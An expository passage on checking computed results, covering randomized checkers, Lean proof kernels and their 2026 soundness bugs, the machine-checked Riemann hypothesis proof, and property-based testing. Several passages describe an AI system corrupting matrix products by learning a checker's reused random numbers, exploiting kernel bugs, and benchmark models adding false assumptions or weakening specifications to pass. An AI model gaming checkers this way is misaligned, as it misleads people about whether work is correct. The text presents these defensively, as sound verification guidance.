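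The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from the previous section makes a good test case. Its Jacobian determinant should be −2 everywhere. At *x* = 2, *y* = 1, *z* = 3, the derivatives of the three expressions are:

| Expression | by *x* | by *y* | by *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 260 | 27 |
| Second | 237 | 373 | 54 |
| Third | −46 | −12 | −8 |

The determinant of this grid is −233,600 − 152,880 + 386,478 = −2, as expected. To get an error bound, the checker must choose the point at random. The determinant plus 2 has degree at most 18. If the determinant is not always −2 and each coordinate is a random whole number from 1 to 1,800, the probability that it equals −2 at the chosen point is at most 18/1,800, or 1%. Using three independent points reduces this bound to one in a million.

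Doing the full algebra is easy for this map and leaves no doubt. Checking random points is more useful when the full algebra is impractical. The product (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub>)(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>)…(*x*<sub>100</sub> + *y*<sub>100</sub>) has 2<sup>100</sup> terms when multiplied out, but evaluating it at a point takes only 100 additions and 99 multiplications.

In Freivalds's test, each entry of *Dr* is a polynomial of degree 1 in the numbers *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>n</sub>*, and *S* contains only 0 and 1, so *d*/|*S*| is 1/2. The checker can use less randomness by drawing a single number *x* and setting *r* = (1, *x*, *x*<sup>2</sup>, …, *x*<sup>*n*−1</sup>). Each entry of *Dr* is then a polynomial in *x* of degree at most *n* − 1, so choosing *x* from 2*n* values is enough to keep the chance of a miss below 1/2. For *n* = 10,000, this takes 15 random bits instead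 of 10,000, but the powers of *x* soon become very large.

### Questioning the program

Freivalds's test uses only the answer, while Blum and Kannan's program checkers (1989) can also run the program on other inputs and look for contradictions. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Blum's original definition, in which the user sets the required confidence with a number *k*. If a program *P* is correct on every input, the checker must accept it with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. If *P*'s answer on the input being checked is wrong, the checker must report a bug with at least the same probability. If *P* is right on that input but wrong on some other, the checker may give either verdict.

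Every solvable problem has a useless checker of this kind, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. Kompella and Adleman therefore call a checker fast only if its work, not counting the time *P* takes to answer questions, grows more slowly than the work of solving the problem by any method. When the best method is unknown, they compare the checker with the best known method and write "fast" in quotation marks. Because of the 9/4 result, Freivalds's test counts as fast without the quotation marks.

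Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism tests a program *P*'s answer by running *P* on further inputs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose *P* reports that graphs *G* and *H* are isomorphic. The checker marks one point in each graph and runs *P* to see whether the marked graphs are still isomorphic. If not, it tries another point of *H*. Once it finds a match, it moves on to the next point of *G*.

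If the program is correct, the checker obtains a complete renaming, a certificate it can confirm line by line. If *P* rejects every possible match for some point, this contradicts its earlier answer, and the checker reports a bug.

A "not isomorphic" answer offers no renaming to confirm, so the checker uses shuffled copies:

1. Toss a coin to choose *G* or *H*, and keep the result hidden from *P*.
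2. Rename the points of the chosen graph at random.
3. Ask *P* whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to *G*.
4. Report a bug if *P* says "no" to a copy of *G* or "yes" to a copy of *H*.

If the graphs are different, a correct program passes every time. Now suppose *P* wrongly says that the square 1–2–3–4–1 (*G*) and the square 1–3–2–4–1 (*H*) are different, when they are isomorphic. There are only three ways to draw a square through four numbered points, and shuffling either graph produces each of them with probability 1/3. If *P* receives the square 1–2–4–3–1, for example, it is equally likely to have come from *G* or *H*. Any answer *P* gives therefore matches the coin with probability 1/2, so *P* passes *k* rounds with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

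More computing power would not help *P*, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin. Groupprops' *Graph isomorphism problem* describes the same exchange as a game in which Arthur hides the coin and Merlin, who has infinite computing power, has to name the graph.

This checker can reject a correct answer from a language model, because the definition guarantees acceptance only for programs that are correct on every input. Suppose a model correctly says that two graphs are different, and then has an independent 99% chance of answering each question about a shuffled copy correctly. It passes twenty rounds with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%, so the checker rejects its correct answer 18% of the time.

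A checker that allows up to three mistakes in twenty rounds would reject fewer than one in 20,000 of these correct answers. It would also accept a wrong answer with probability 0.13%, up from about one in a million. Bringing that probability back down would take more rounds.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

Asking random questions can sometimes correct a wrong answer as well as detect it. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to do this for functions with a suitable structure. The simplest examples are linear functions, for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

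Suppose a program *P* is meant to compute *f*(*x*) = 7*x*, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. *P* is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including 20, for which it returns 40 instead of 140 − 101 = 39. Instead of running *P* on 20, a user who wants *f*(20) can draw a random *r* from 0 to 100 and compute *P*(20 + *r*) − *P*(*r*). If *r* = 50, the program returns *P*(70) = 86 and *P*(50) = 47, and the difference is 39.

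Each question on its own is a uniformly random input, whatever the original input was. At most five values of *r* make the first question a bad input, and at most five make the second one bad, so the method fails with probability at most 10/101. Repeating it eleven times with a new random *r* each time and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in 3,000.

The method relies on *P* being right on most inputs. A user can test part of this by drawing random *x* and *y* and checking that *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*). A program that almost always passes must agree with some linear function on most inputs, but it may be the wrong one, since a program that computes 8*x* instead of 7*x* also passes every time. The user must therefore also check that the corrected program gives one known value, such as *f*(1) = 7.

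Kompella and Adleman use a similar random shift to check modular exponentiation, the central operation in RSA encryption. The program being checked is supposed to return the remainder when *a<sup>b</sup>* is divided by *m*. The checker first establishes that the program is right for most exponents, starting with small exponents and repeatedly doubling their length. It then draws a random *f* and tests whether the program's answers satisfy *a<sup>b</sup>* × *a<sup>f</sup>* = *a*<sup>*b*+*f*</sup> modulo *m*.

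The checker's work grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *b*, while the work of computing the answer the usual way grows with the logarithm of *b*. For a 2,048-bit exponent, these values are 11 and 2,048. But the published procedure repeats its tests many times at each length, so the check can take fewer multiplications for large enough exponents and still take more at the sizes people use. With *k* = 20, the first stage alone takes about 19,000 multiplications for a 2,048-bit exponent, whereas repeated squaring takes at most about 4,100.

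### When the generator can see the draw or try again

The error bound for Freivalds's test holds for any wrong product, whether it comes from a random slip, a systematic bug or an attempt to deceive, because the checker supplies the randomness. Running a program on random test inputs gives a weaker guarantee, since a bug that affects one input in a billion will probably escape a thousand tests.

The bound holds only if the generator settles on *C* before the checker draws *r*. If the generator knows that *r* has a zero in position *j*, it can put any numbers in column *j* of *C* without being caught. Using twenty known lists doesn't fix this, because an error in one row of *C* goes undetected if it satisfies twenty linear equations, and with 10,000 entries to adjust, those equations always have non-zero solutions. A coding agent that can read the checker's source code and its fixed random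 seed could find one.

Wasserman and Blum (1997), in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, recommend preparing random numbers in advance and reusing them in real-time systems. If a device always multiplies by the same *n* × *n* matrix *A*, a checker can compute *rA* once for a stored random vector *r*. It can then test each claim that *y* = *Ax* by comparing *r* · *y* with (*rA*) · *x*, which takes about 2*n* multiplications instead of *n*<sup>2</sup>. This is reasonable protection against hardware faults, which don't depend on the stored numbers.

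If a checker reuses its random numbers, an AI system that sees the verdicts can learn about those numbers by trial and error. Suppose a checker for 10,000 by 10,000 matrix products always uses the same twenty random lists of zeros and ones. The AI system adds 1 to one entry of a correct product and subtracts 1 from another entry in the same row. The altered product passes if, in each of the twenty lists, the numbers for those two columns are the same. There are about 50 million pairs of columns, and on average 48 of them match in this way. Once the AI system finds such a pair, it can corrupt every later product in the same way.

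Drawing fresh random numbers for each candidate, after the generator has submitted it, prevents this kind of learning. The chance that a wrong answer passes still grows with the number of attempts. If a generator submits a million wrong products and each is checked with twenty new rounds, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 61%. With forty rounds each, that chance falls below one in a million.

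## Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can confirm each one by applying a fixed rule. It avoids the chance of error that a random check always leaves, and it isn't limited to claims with a suitable structure. Its conclusion can also cover infinitely many cases at once. Writing proofs in this form used to take a great deal of expert labour, but AI systems can now do much of it.

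### What the kernel does

A file in Lean, the proof assistant mentioned earlier, contains definitions, which fix the meaning of terms such as "prime number", statements that use those terms, and proofs. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any two claims A and B, "A and B" implies "B and A". The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the left side into a proof of the right side. Here *h* stands for any proof of "A and B".

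The part of Lean that checks proofs is a small program called the kernel. It works through the second line from the inside out:

1. Since *h* proves "A and B", *h.right* proves B and *h.left* proves A.
2. The rule *And.intro* joins proofs of two claims into a proof of both, in the order given. Here the order is B, then A, so the result proves "B and A".
3. The whole function therefore turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". This matches the first line, so the kernel accepts.

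If *h.left* and *h.right* were swapped, the function would prove that "A and B" implies "A and B". That is true, but it isn't the stated theorem, so the kernel would reject the proof.

People rarely write out every step of a longer proof. They use tactics, which are programs that build the steps for them. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* shows that a single tactic, *grind*, can prove this theorem. The user doesn't have to trust the tactic, or an AI system that writes proofs, because the kernel checks the finished proof. In August 2026, Claude agents spent eleven days writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

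### The trusted base

The kernel's check is reliable only if everything in the trusted base is correct. For a Lean proof, the trusted base is the theorem's statement, the definitions that statement uses, the axioms behind the proof and the kernel. The rest, which may include millions of lines of intermediate results, can come from an untrusted source.

No program can confirm that a formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one (*Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference).

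The axioms are easier to check, because one command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard. Roughly, they let a proof treat two claims as equal if each implies the other, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and group related objects and treat them as equal. Any other axiom on the list is a warning sign. For example, an author can write *sorry* in place of a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference explains that Lean records this as an extra axiom, even if the theorem depends on the gap only indirectly.

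Lean's logic assumes slightly more than ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if ZFC is still free of them after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, go further and show that Lean and this extended ZFC prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

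A bug found in September 2026 shows why a proof's list of axioms is worth reading. Lean can run a long computation as compiled machine code and accept the result as an axiom, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. These results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. Lean's editor marked the resulting "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, but the proof's list of axioms included one for the compiled computation.

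### How two kernels accepted a false proof

The kernel can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traces the error to a missing check. Lean's kernel rewrites certain complicated definitions in a simpler form before checking them. This could remove unused parts of a definition, so someone could hide a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it.

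An older version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, also wrongly accepted the expression hidden in Kumar's proof. It should have caught the problem, because it checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. That bug was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because it had copied that part of the design.

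The fix for the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel came an hour after the bug report and was the second such fix in a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the earlier bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect users who checked proofs separately. The Collatz bug did affect those users, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

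Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questions the need for extra kernels. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He prefers a design in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so proofs need not be stored.

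Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using a cybersecurity AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was deliberately searching for bugs, so these mistakes are not the example Paulson was asking for, a false proof that someone was relying on. They do show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof.

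The bugs prompted work on kernels with their own proofs. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel proved never to accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that a fault in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche misbehave. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A compiler fault would have to occur in both Lean and Rust to make both kernels misbehave.

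The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a bug in the official kernel could still compromise the new one, but only if it affected that proof. Since October, Lean has included four extra kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them.

One fear behind this work was that an AI system might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem, because that is easier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try this without an explicit request.

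### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a much larger proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines and no comments. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument. There was also no paper for a referee to read.

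The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria, which a blog post had set out nine days earlier:

1. The formal statement is the correct one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one.
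4. The proof is valid.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits in a few lines. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and is closely tied to the distribution of primes. In Mathlib's version, if the function is zero at *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, except at the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. This version also excludes *s* = 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it some value. Experts had vetted this definition in Mathlib, and the proof did not depend directly on any other library.

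For the second criterion, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This comparison would have exposed any altered definition in Mathlib.

The third check guards against a library that gives a familiar name to an easier theorem. Volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imported only Mathlib and stated the theorems without proving them. Two separate tools then compared the challenge with what Alpöge's library proved. One of them, comparator, takes a list of theorem names and permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Both confirmed that the library proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

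The axiom audit also found no problems, since the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems in the release depended only on the three standard axioms. This check mattered because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Exploiting that bug would have added another axiom to the list.

To settle the fourth criterion, people ran several kernels. Sutherland's page recorded these results by late evening on 20 November:

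| Kernel | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not given |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files, five only after a rerun | Not given |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | Not given |
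| lean4lean, version bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the files | Not given |

Added up over all threads (computations run in parallel), con-leche's check took about three and a half hours of computing time and nanoda's took about 37 hours. According to the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, finding the proof took from 6 October to 16 November.

None of the failed runs found an error in the proof. The bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one kind of definition that the proof used, though the newest con-leche did. On five files, lean4lean stopped at its default step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. These kernels are incomplete checkers, so an automated system that treated every result except "accept" as a rejection would have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

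Lean's official kernel was also slow on the exported proof because it uses only one thread. Maier reports that these runs had not finished by the morning of 22 November, the day after the certification, although the same kernel had accepted every file separately.

### Why the kernels read an export

Compiling a Lean library runs code from it, because tactics are programs. That code can delete files or tamper with Lean's memory. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs from people who may be trying to deceive the user, and recommends building them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the code can do.

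The build produces an export, a plain list of definitions, statements and proof steps. For the Riemann hypothesis, the export was 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. A kernel reads the export as data and runs nothing in it, so malicious code in the original files can't interfere with the check. Maier reports that a second build inside a sandbox produced an identical export.

Exports also let other people repeat a check with fewer computing resources. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post that set out the four criteria, describes a review of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, done at the company's request. The 13 million lines used up all the memory on the reviewer's computer, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who downloads the Riemann export can skip compilation and run con-leche with about 50 gigabytes.

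A much shorter proof followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the original in about 76,000 lines without changing the theorem statements. They also posted a more readable 300,000-line version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six available kernels, including the official one, accepted the compact version after a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs had the same result.

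### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

All of this would be worthless if Mathlib's statement were wrong, and formal statements are easy to get wrong. The Xena post shows this with a simple attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

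People would soon notice that mistake, because a sound kernel rejects any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found statements that are true only because no object meets their contradictory assumptions. It also found errors caused by subtraction. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because −2 is not a natural number.

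When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this rule to build a fake proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement requires the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even target from 6 upwards. For a target of 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0.

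All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it proves what it states. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 targets with ordinary arithmetic, and the pair gave the right sum for only one. Adding kernels does not protect against this kind of error.

A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of those doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

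A person has to check that a formal statement means what was intended, and some statements take far more work to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines on top of well-tested definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in October, relies on about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not, as of mid-November, met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the proof's definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification.

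The post argues that Axiom's proof is the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The proof is reasonable evidence against many mistakes, since leaving a real group off the list would make the classification false and therefore unprovable. It provides less evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem too weak.

### A certified proof that nobody could explain

Certification showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true but did not give mathematicians an explanation they could follow. Thousands of published results assume it, and their authors can now rely on it. But a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem needs to know why it works. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude but chose not to publish it, because it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

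Rubinstein began a shorter guide with the help of several AI systems. The second draft, dated the day after the certification, had 265 pages. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and two estimates, but it did not fully prove any of the thirteen.

### Proving that programs are correct

The same method works for software. The theorem is then a specification of what a program must do, and the proof covers every permitted input, whereas tests cover only the inputs tested. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification requires the output to be a valid list of bits representing the sum of the two inputs. The program can carry digits in any way that meets this requirement.

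In Lean, the programmer or an AI system writes the program and a proof about it, and the kernel checks the proof. Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, automate more of the proof. They translate the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to a solver related to the SAT solvers described earlier. Whoever writes the program adds hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. This saves work but adds the translation and the solver to the trusted base.

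Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages from failed ones.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

These figures date from September 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. Progress was already fast: on a separate set of Dafny programs that needed only a proof, the best result had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model and 96% for all the models together. The researchers attribute the low scores in Lean mostly to training that had focused on mathematics instead of code. Most of their tasks needed fewer than 100 lines.

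Some models tried to get past the checker without proving that the program met its specification. They added a false assumption, from which any conclusion follows, or changed the specification to one that every program meets. The researchers blocked these tricks by scanning the output for them and preventing the model from changing the specification, much as comparator keeps the challenge file separate from the submitted proof.

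The specifications were a bigger problem. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

Larger programs need many specifications, and one unproved specification can matter more than all the proved ones. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build whole verified software projects in Lean. It gives credit only when an agent proves every specification, because easy ones would otherwise inflate the score and a missing proof may mean that the program violates the specification.

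In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. By itself, this theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes files smaller, because a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The agents also proved results about the compression format.

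kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent ran the software about 106 million times on altered and malformed files, without being told that parts of it were verified. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A 156-byte file could contain a false data size of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, which pushed the total past the largest number it could store, so the total wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes of memory for a read that could be far larger.

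The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. Nobody had proved anything about this part. It used the size recorded in a file without checking it, and crashed when it ran out of memory. The ordinary *unzip* program first compares the recorded size with the actual file. A proof would have ruled out the crash only if someone had thought to include this check in the specification.

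## How property-based testing works

Few programs come with proofs like lean-zip's. Property-based testing is a cheaper way to check a general claim about a program, by running it on many generated inputs and testing the claim on each one. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximation of this statement:

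for all *x*, if pre(*x*) then *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the program and *x* is an input. The precondition, pre, defines which inputs are valid, and the property, *P*, is the relation that must hold between the input and the output. For a square-root function, the precondition could be that *x* is at least 0, and the property could be that the output squared is very close to *x*. The test checks only a sample of the valid inputs because there are usually too many to try them all.

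### From random input to short counterexample

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced a tool of that name for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a widely used equivalent for Python. Both run the same loop:

1. The input generator draws an input.
2. The tool runs the program on it.
3. The oracle, the part of the test that judges outputs, checks whether the property holds.
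4. If it holds, the tool draws another input, up to a set number.
5. If it fails, the tool looks for a smaller input that still fails, and reports the smallest one it finds.

The programmer writes the oracle and builds the input generator from ready-made parts, such as "a list of integers". Both tools stop after 100 passing inputs by default. Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* shows how to change the number.

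Here is a faulty sorting function with a Hypothesis test:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def my_sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_my_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The line starting with *@given* is the input generator, and the last line is the oracle, which compares each number in the output with the next one. The function is wrong because *set* keeps only one copy of each number, so 5, 2, 5 becomes 2, 5. The test still passes because it checks only the order of the output, as does the faulty check in Gyurova's sorting example.

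This mistake is easy to make. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing for AI-written code, and its example test for sorting checks only the order. One more line fixes the problem:

```python
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

*Counter* records how many times each number occurs, so the new line requires the output to be a permutation of the input. For any list of integers, only one output is both in order and a permutation of the input. The oracle therefore rejects every wrong output, so a faulty sorting function can pass only if the test never generates an input that exposes the fault.

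Suppose the first failing input is [7, −3, 12, 7, 5]. Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. It can delete −3, 12 and 5, which leaves [7, 7], and then replace both 7s with 0. Deleting either 0 would make the test pass, so Hypothesis reports [0, 0]. This shows that the fault involves repeated numbers, not negative numbers or long lists.

Shrinking can also locate the boundary of a bug. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an addition function that subtracts by mistake when its first argument is above 10,000. The test checks that swapping the arguments doesn't change the result, and Hypothesis reports the failing pair 10,001 and 1. A first argument of 10,000 doesn't trigger the bug, and a second argument of 0 hides it, because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same answer.

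The original QuickCheck did not shrink inputs. Claessen and Hughes credit Andy Gill with an early version of shrinking, which searched for a smaller counterexample among the parts of a failing input. When an AI system wrote the program, the shrunk input can go into its next prompt as a short description of the fault, as *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines* (Keefer, 2026) recommends.

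### Kinds of property

A test with random inputs can compare the output with the right answer only if it computes that answer itself. Hughes's *How to Specify it!* gives the example of a function that reverses a list. To predict its output, the test would have to reimplement the function, which is no easier than writing it the first time and risks repeating the same mistakes. Several kinds of property avoid this duplication.

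A contract is a condition on the result of a single call. The two conditions for sorting are a contract. Another comes from the 367 Python tests that de Oliveira and colleagues classified, and it checks a function that merges two dictionaries (tables of keys and values). The result must contain every entry in the second dictionary, and every entry in the first unless the second has a different value for the same key. Like the first sorting test, this contract would accept some wrong results, such as a merge that added an entry found in neither dictionary.

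A round-trip property holds when applying an operation and then its inverse returns the original value. Keefer's example converts a user's name and email address into text and back. The programmer can test this without knowing what the text should look like. But a pair of functions that changed nothing would also pass, as with lean-zip's main theorem.

The most common kind of test in de Oliveira and colleagues' sample, at 30%, compares the program with a trusted reference, which may be much slower. Claessen and Hughes compared two programs they had written to check whether a set of logical clauses is contradictory, one using a straightforward method and the other a more complicated one. Running both on random clauses revealed three bugs. Both programs assumed that no clause lists the same item twice, and the complicated one also assumed that no clause is empty. This kind of comparison can't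 reveal a mistake that leads both programs to the same wrong answer.

A metamorphic property relates the results of two or more runs, so it needs no reference. For example, deleting two keys from a search tree should leave the same tree whichever is deleted first. Similarly, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. Claessen and Hughes show that if the programmer forgets to swap the order in this property, QuickCheck immediately reports the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample. The reversal function is correct in this case, and the error is in the property.

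If software keeps state between operations, the test input can be a sequence of operations, which the test runs on both the software and a simple model. For example, the model for a user registry with a maximum size can be a set of email addresses with the same limit. After each operation, the test checks that the registry and the set contain the same users. If the registry has a limit of one and fails to free a place when a user is removed, the shortest sequence that reveals the bug is to add Ann, remove Ann and add Ben. Shrinking can find this sequence by deleting operations from a longer one.

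A model also helps with cases that a programmer may forget. Keefer tests a similar registry without a model, by filling it with random users, trying to add one more, and checking that the last user's address is absent. If the input generator draws an address that is already registered, a correct registry fails this test. The model would contain that address too, so a correct registry would pass a test that compares the registry with the model.

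### Bin packing

The bin-packing problem is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. Keefer asked a language model for a fast solver and got an approximate one, which Keefer didn't want. It used first-fit decreasing, which takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each in the first bin with enough room.

A test for an exact solver can combine a contract with a slow reference:

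```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 10), max_size=7))
def test_pack(items):
    bins = pack(10, items)
    assert Counter(x for b in bins for x in b) == Counter(items)
    assert all(sum(b) <= 10 for b in bins)
    assert len(bins) == fewest_bins(10, items)
```

The first assertion checks that the solver packed every item exactly once, and the second checks that no bin is overfull. Both checks take little computation for any number of items. The third uses *fewest_bins*, a brute-force function that tries every way of grouping the items and returns the smallest number of bins that works. Seven items can be grouped in 877 ways but fifteen in about 1.4 billion, so the test uses short lists.

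The approximate solver fails on items of sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. It puts both 4s in the first bin and three of the 3s in the second, so the last 3 needs a third bin. Two bins are enough if each holds one 4 and two 3s. The solver's packing is valid, so only the last assertion catches the problem.

Keefer's own test requires *pack* and the reference to return equal results. If both return the bins themselves, this can reject correct answers. Items of sizes 6, 5, 3 and 2 need two bins because 6 and 5 don't fit together, but the 3 and the 2 can go in either bin. One solver might return [6, 3] and [5, 2], while another returns [6, 2] and [5, 3]. Even identical packings would count as different if the solvers listed the bins in a different order. Comparing only the number of bins avoids these false rejects, and the first two assertions check that the solver didn't reach that number by losing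 items or overfilling a bin.

### How many inputs are enough

Suppose each input the generator draws has probability *q* of exposing a bug, independently of the others. All *n* inputs miss the bug with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the test finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of inputs that expose the bug | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
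| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 3% |

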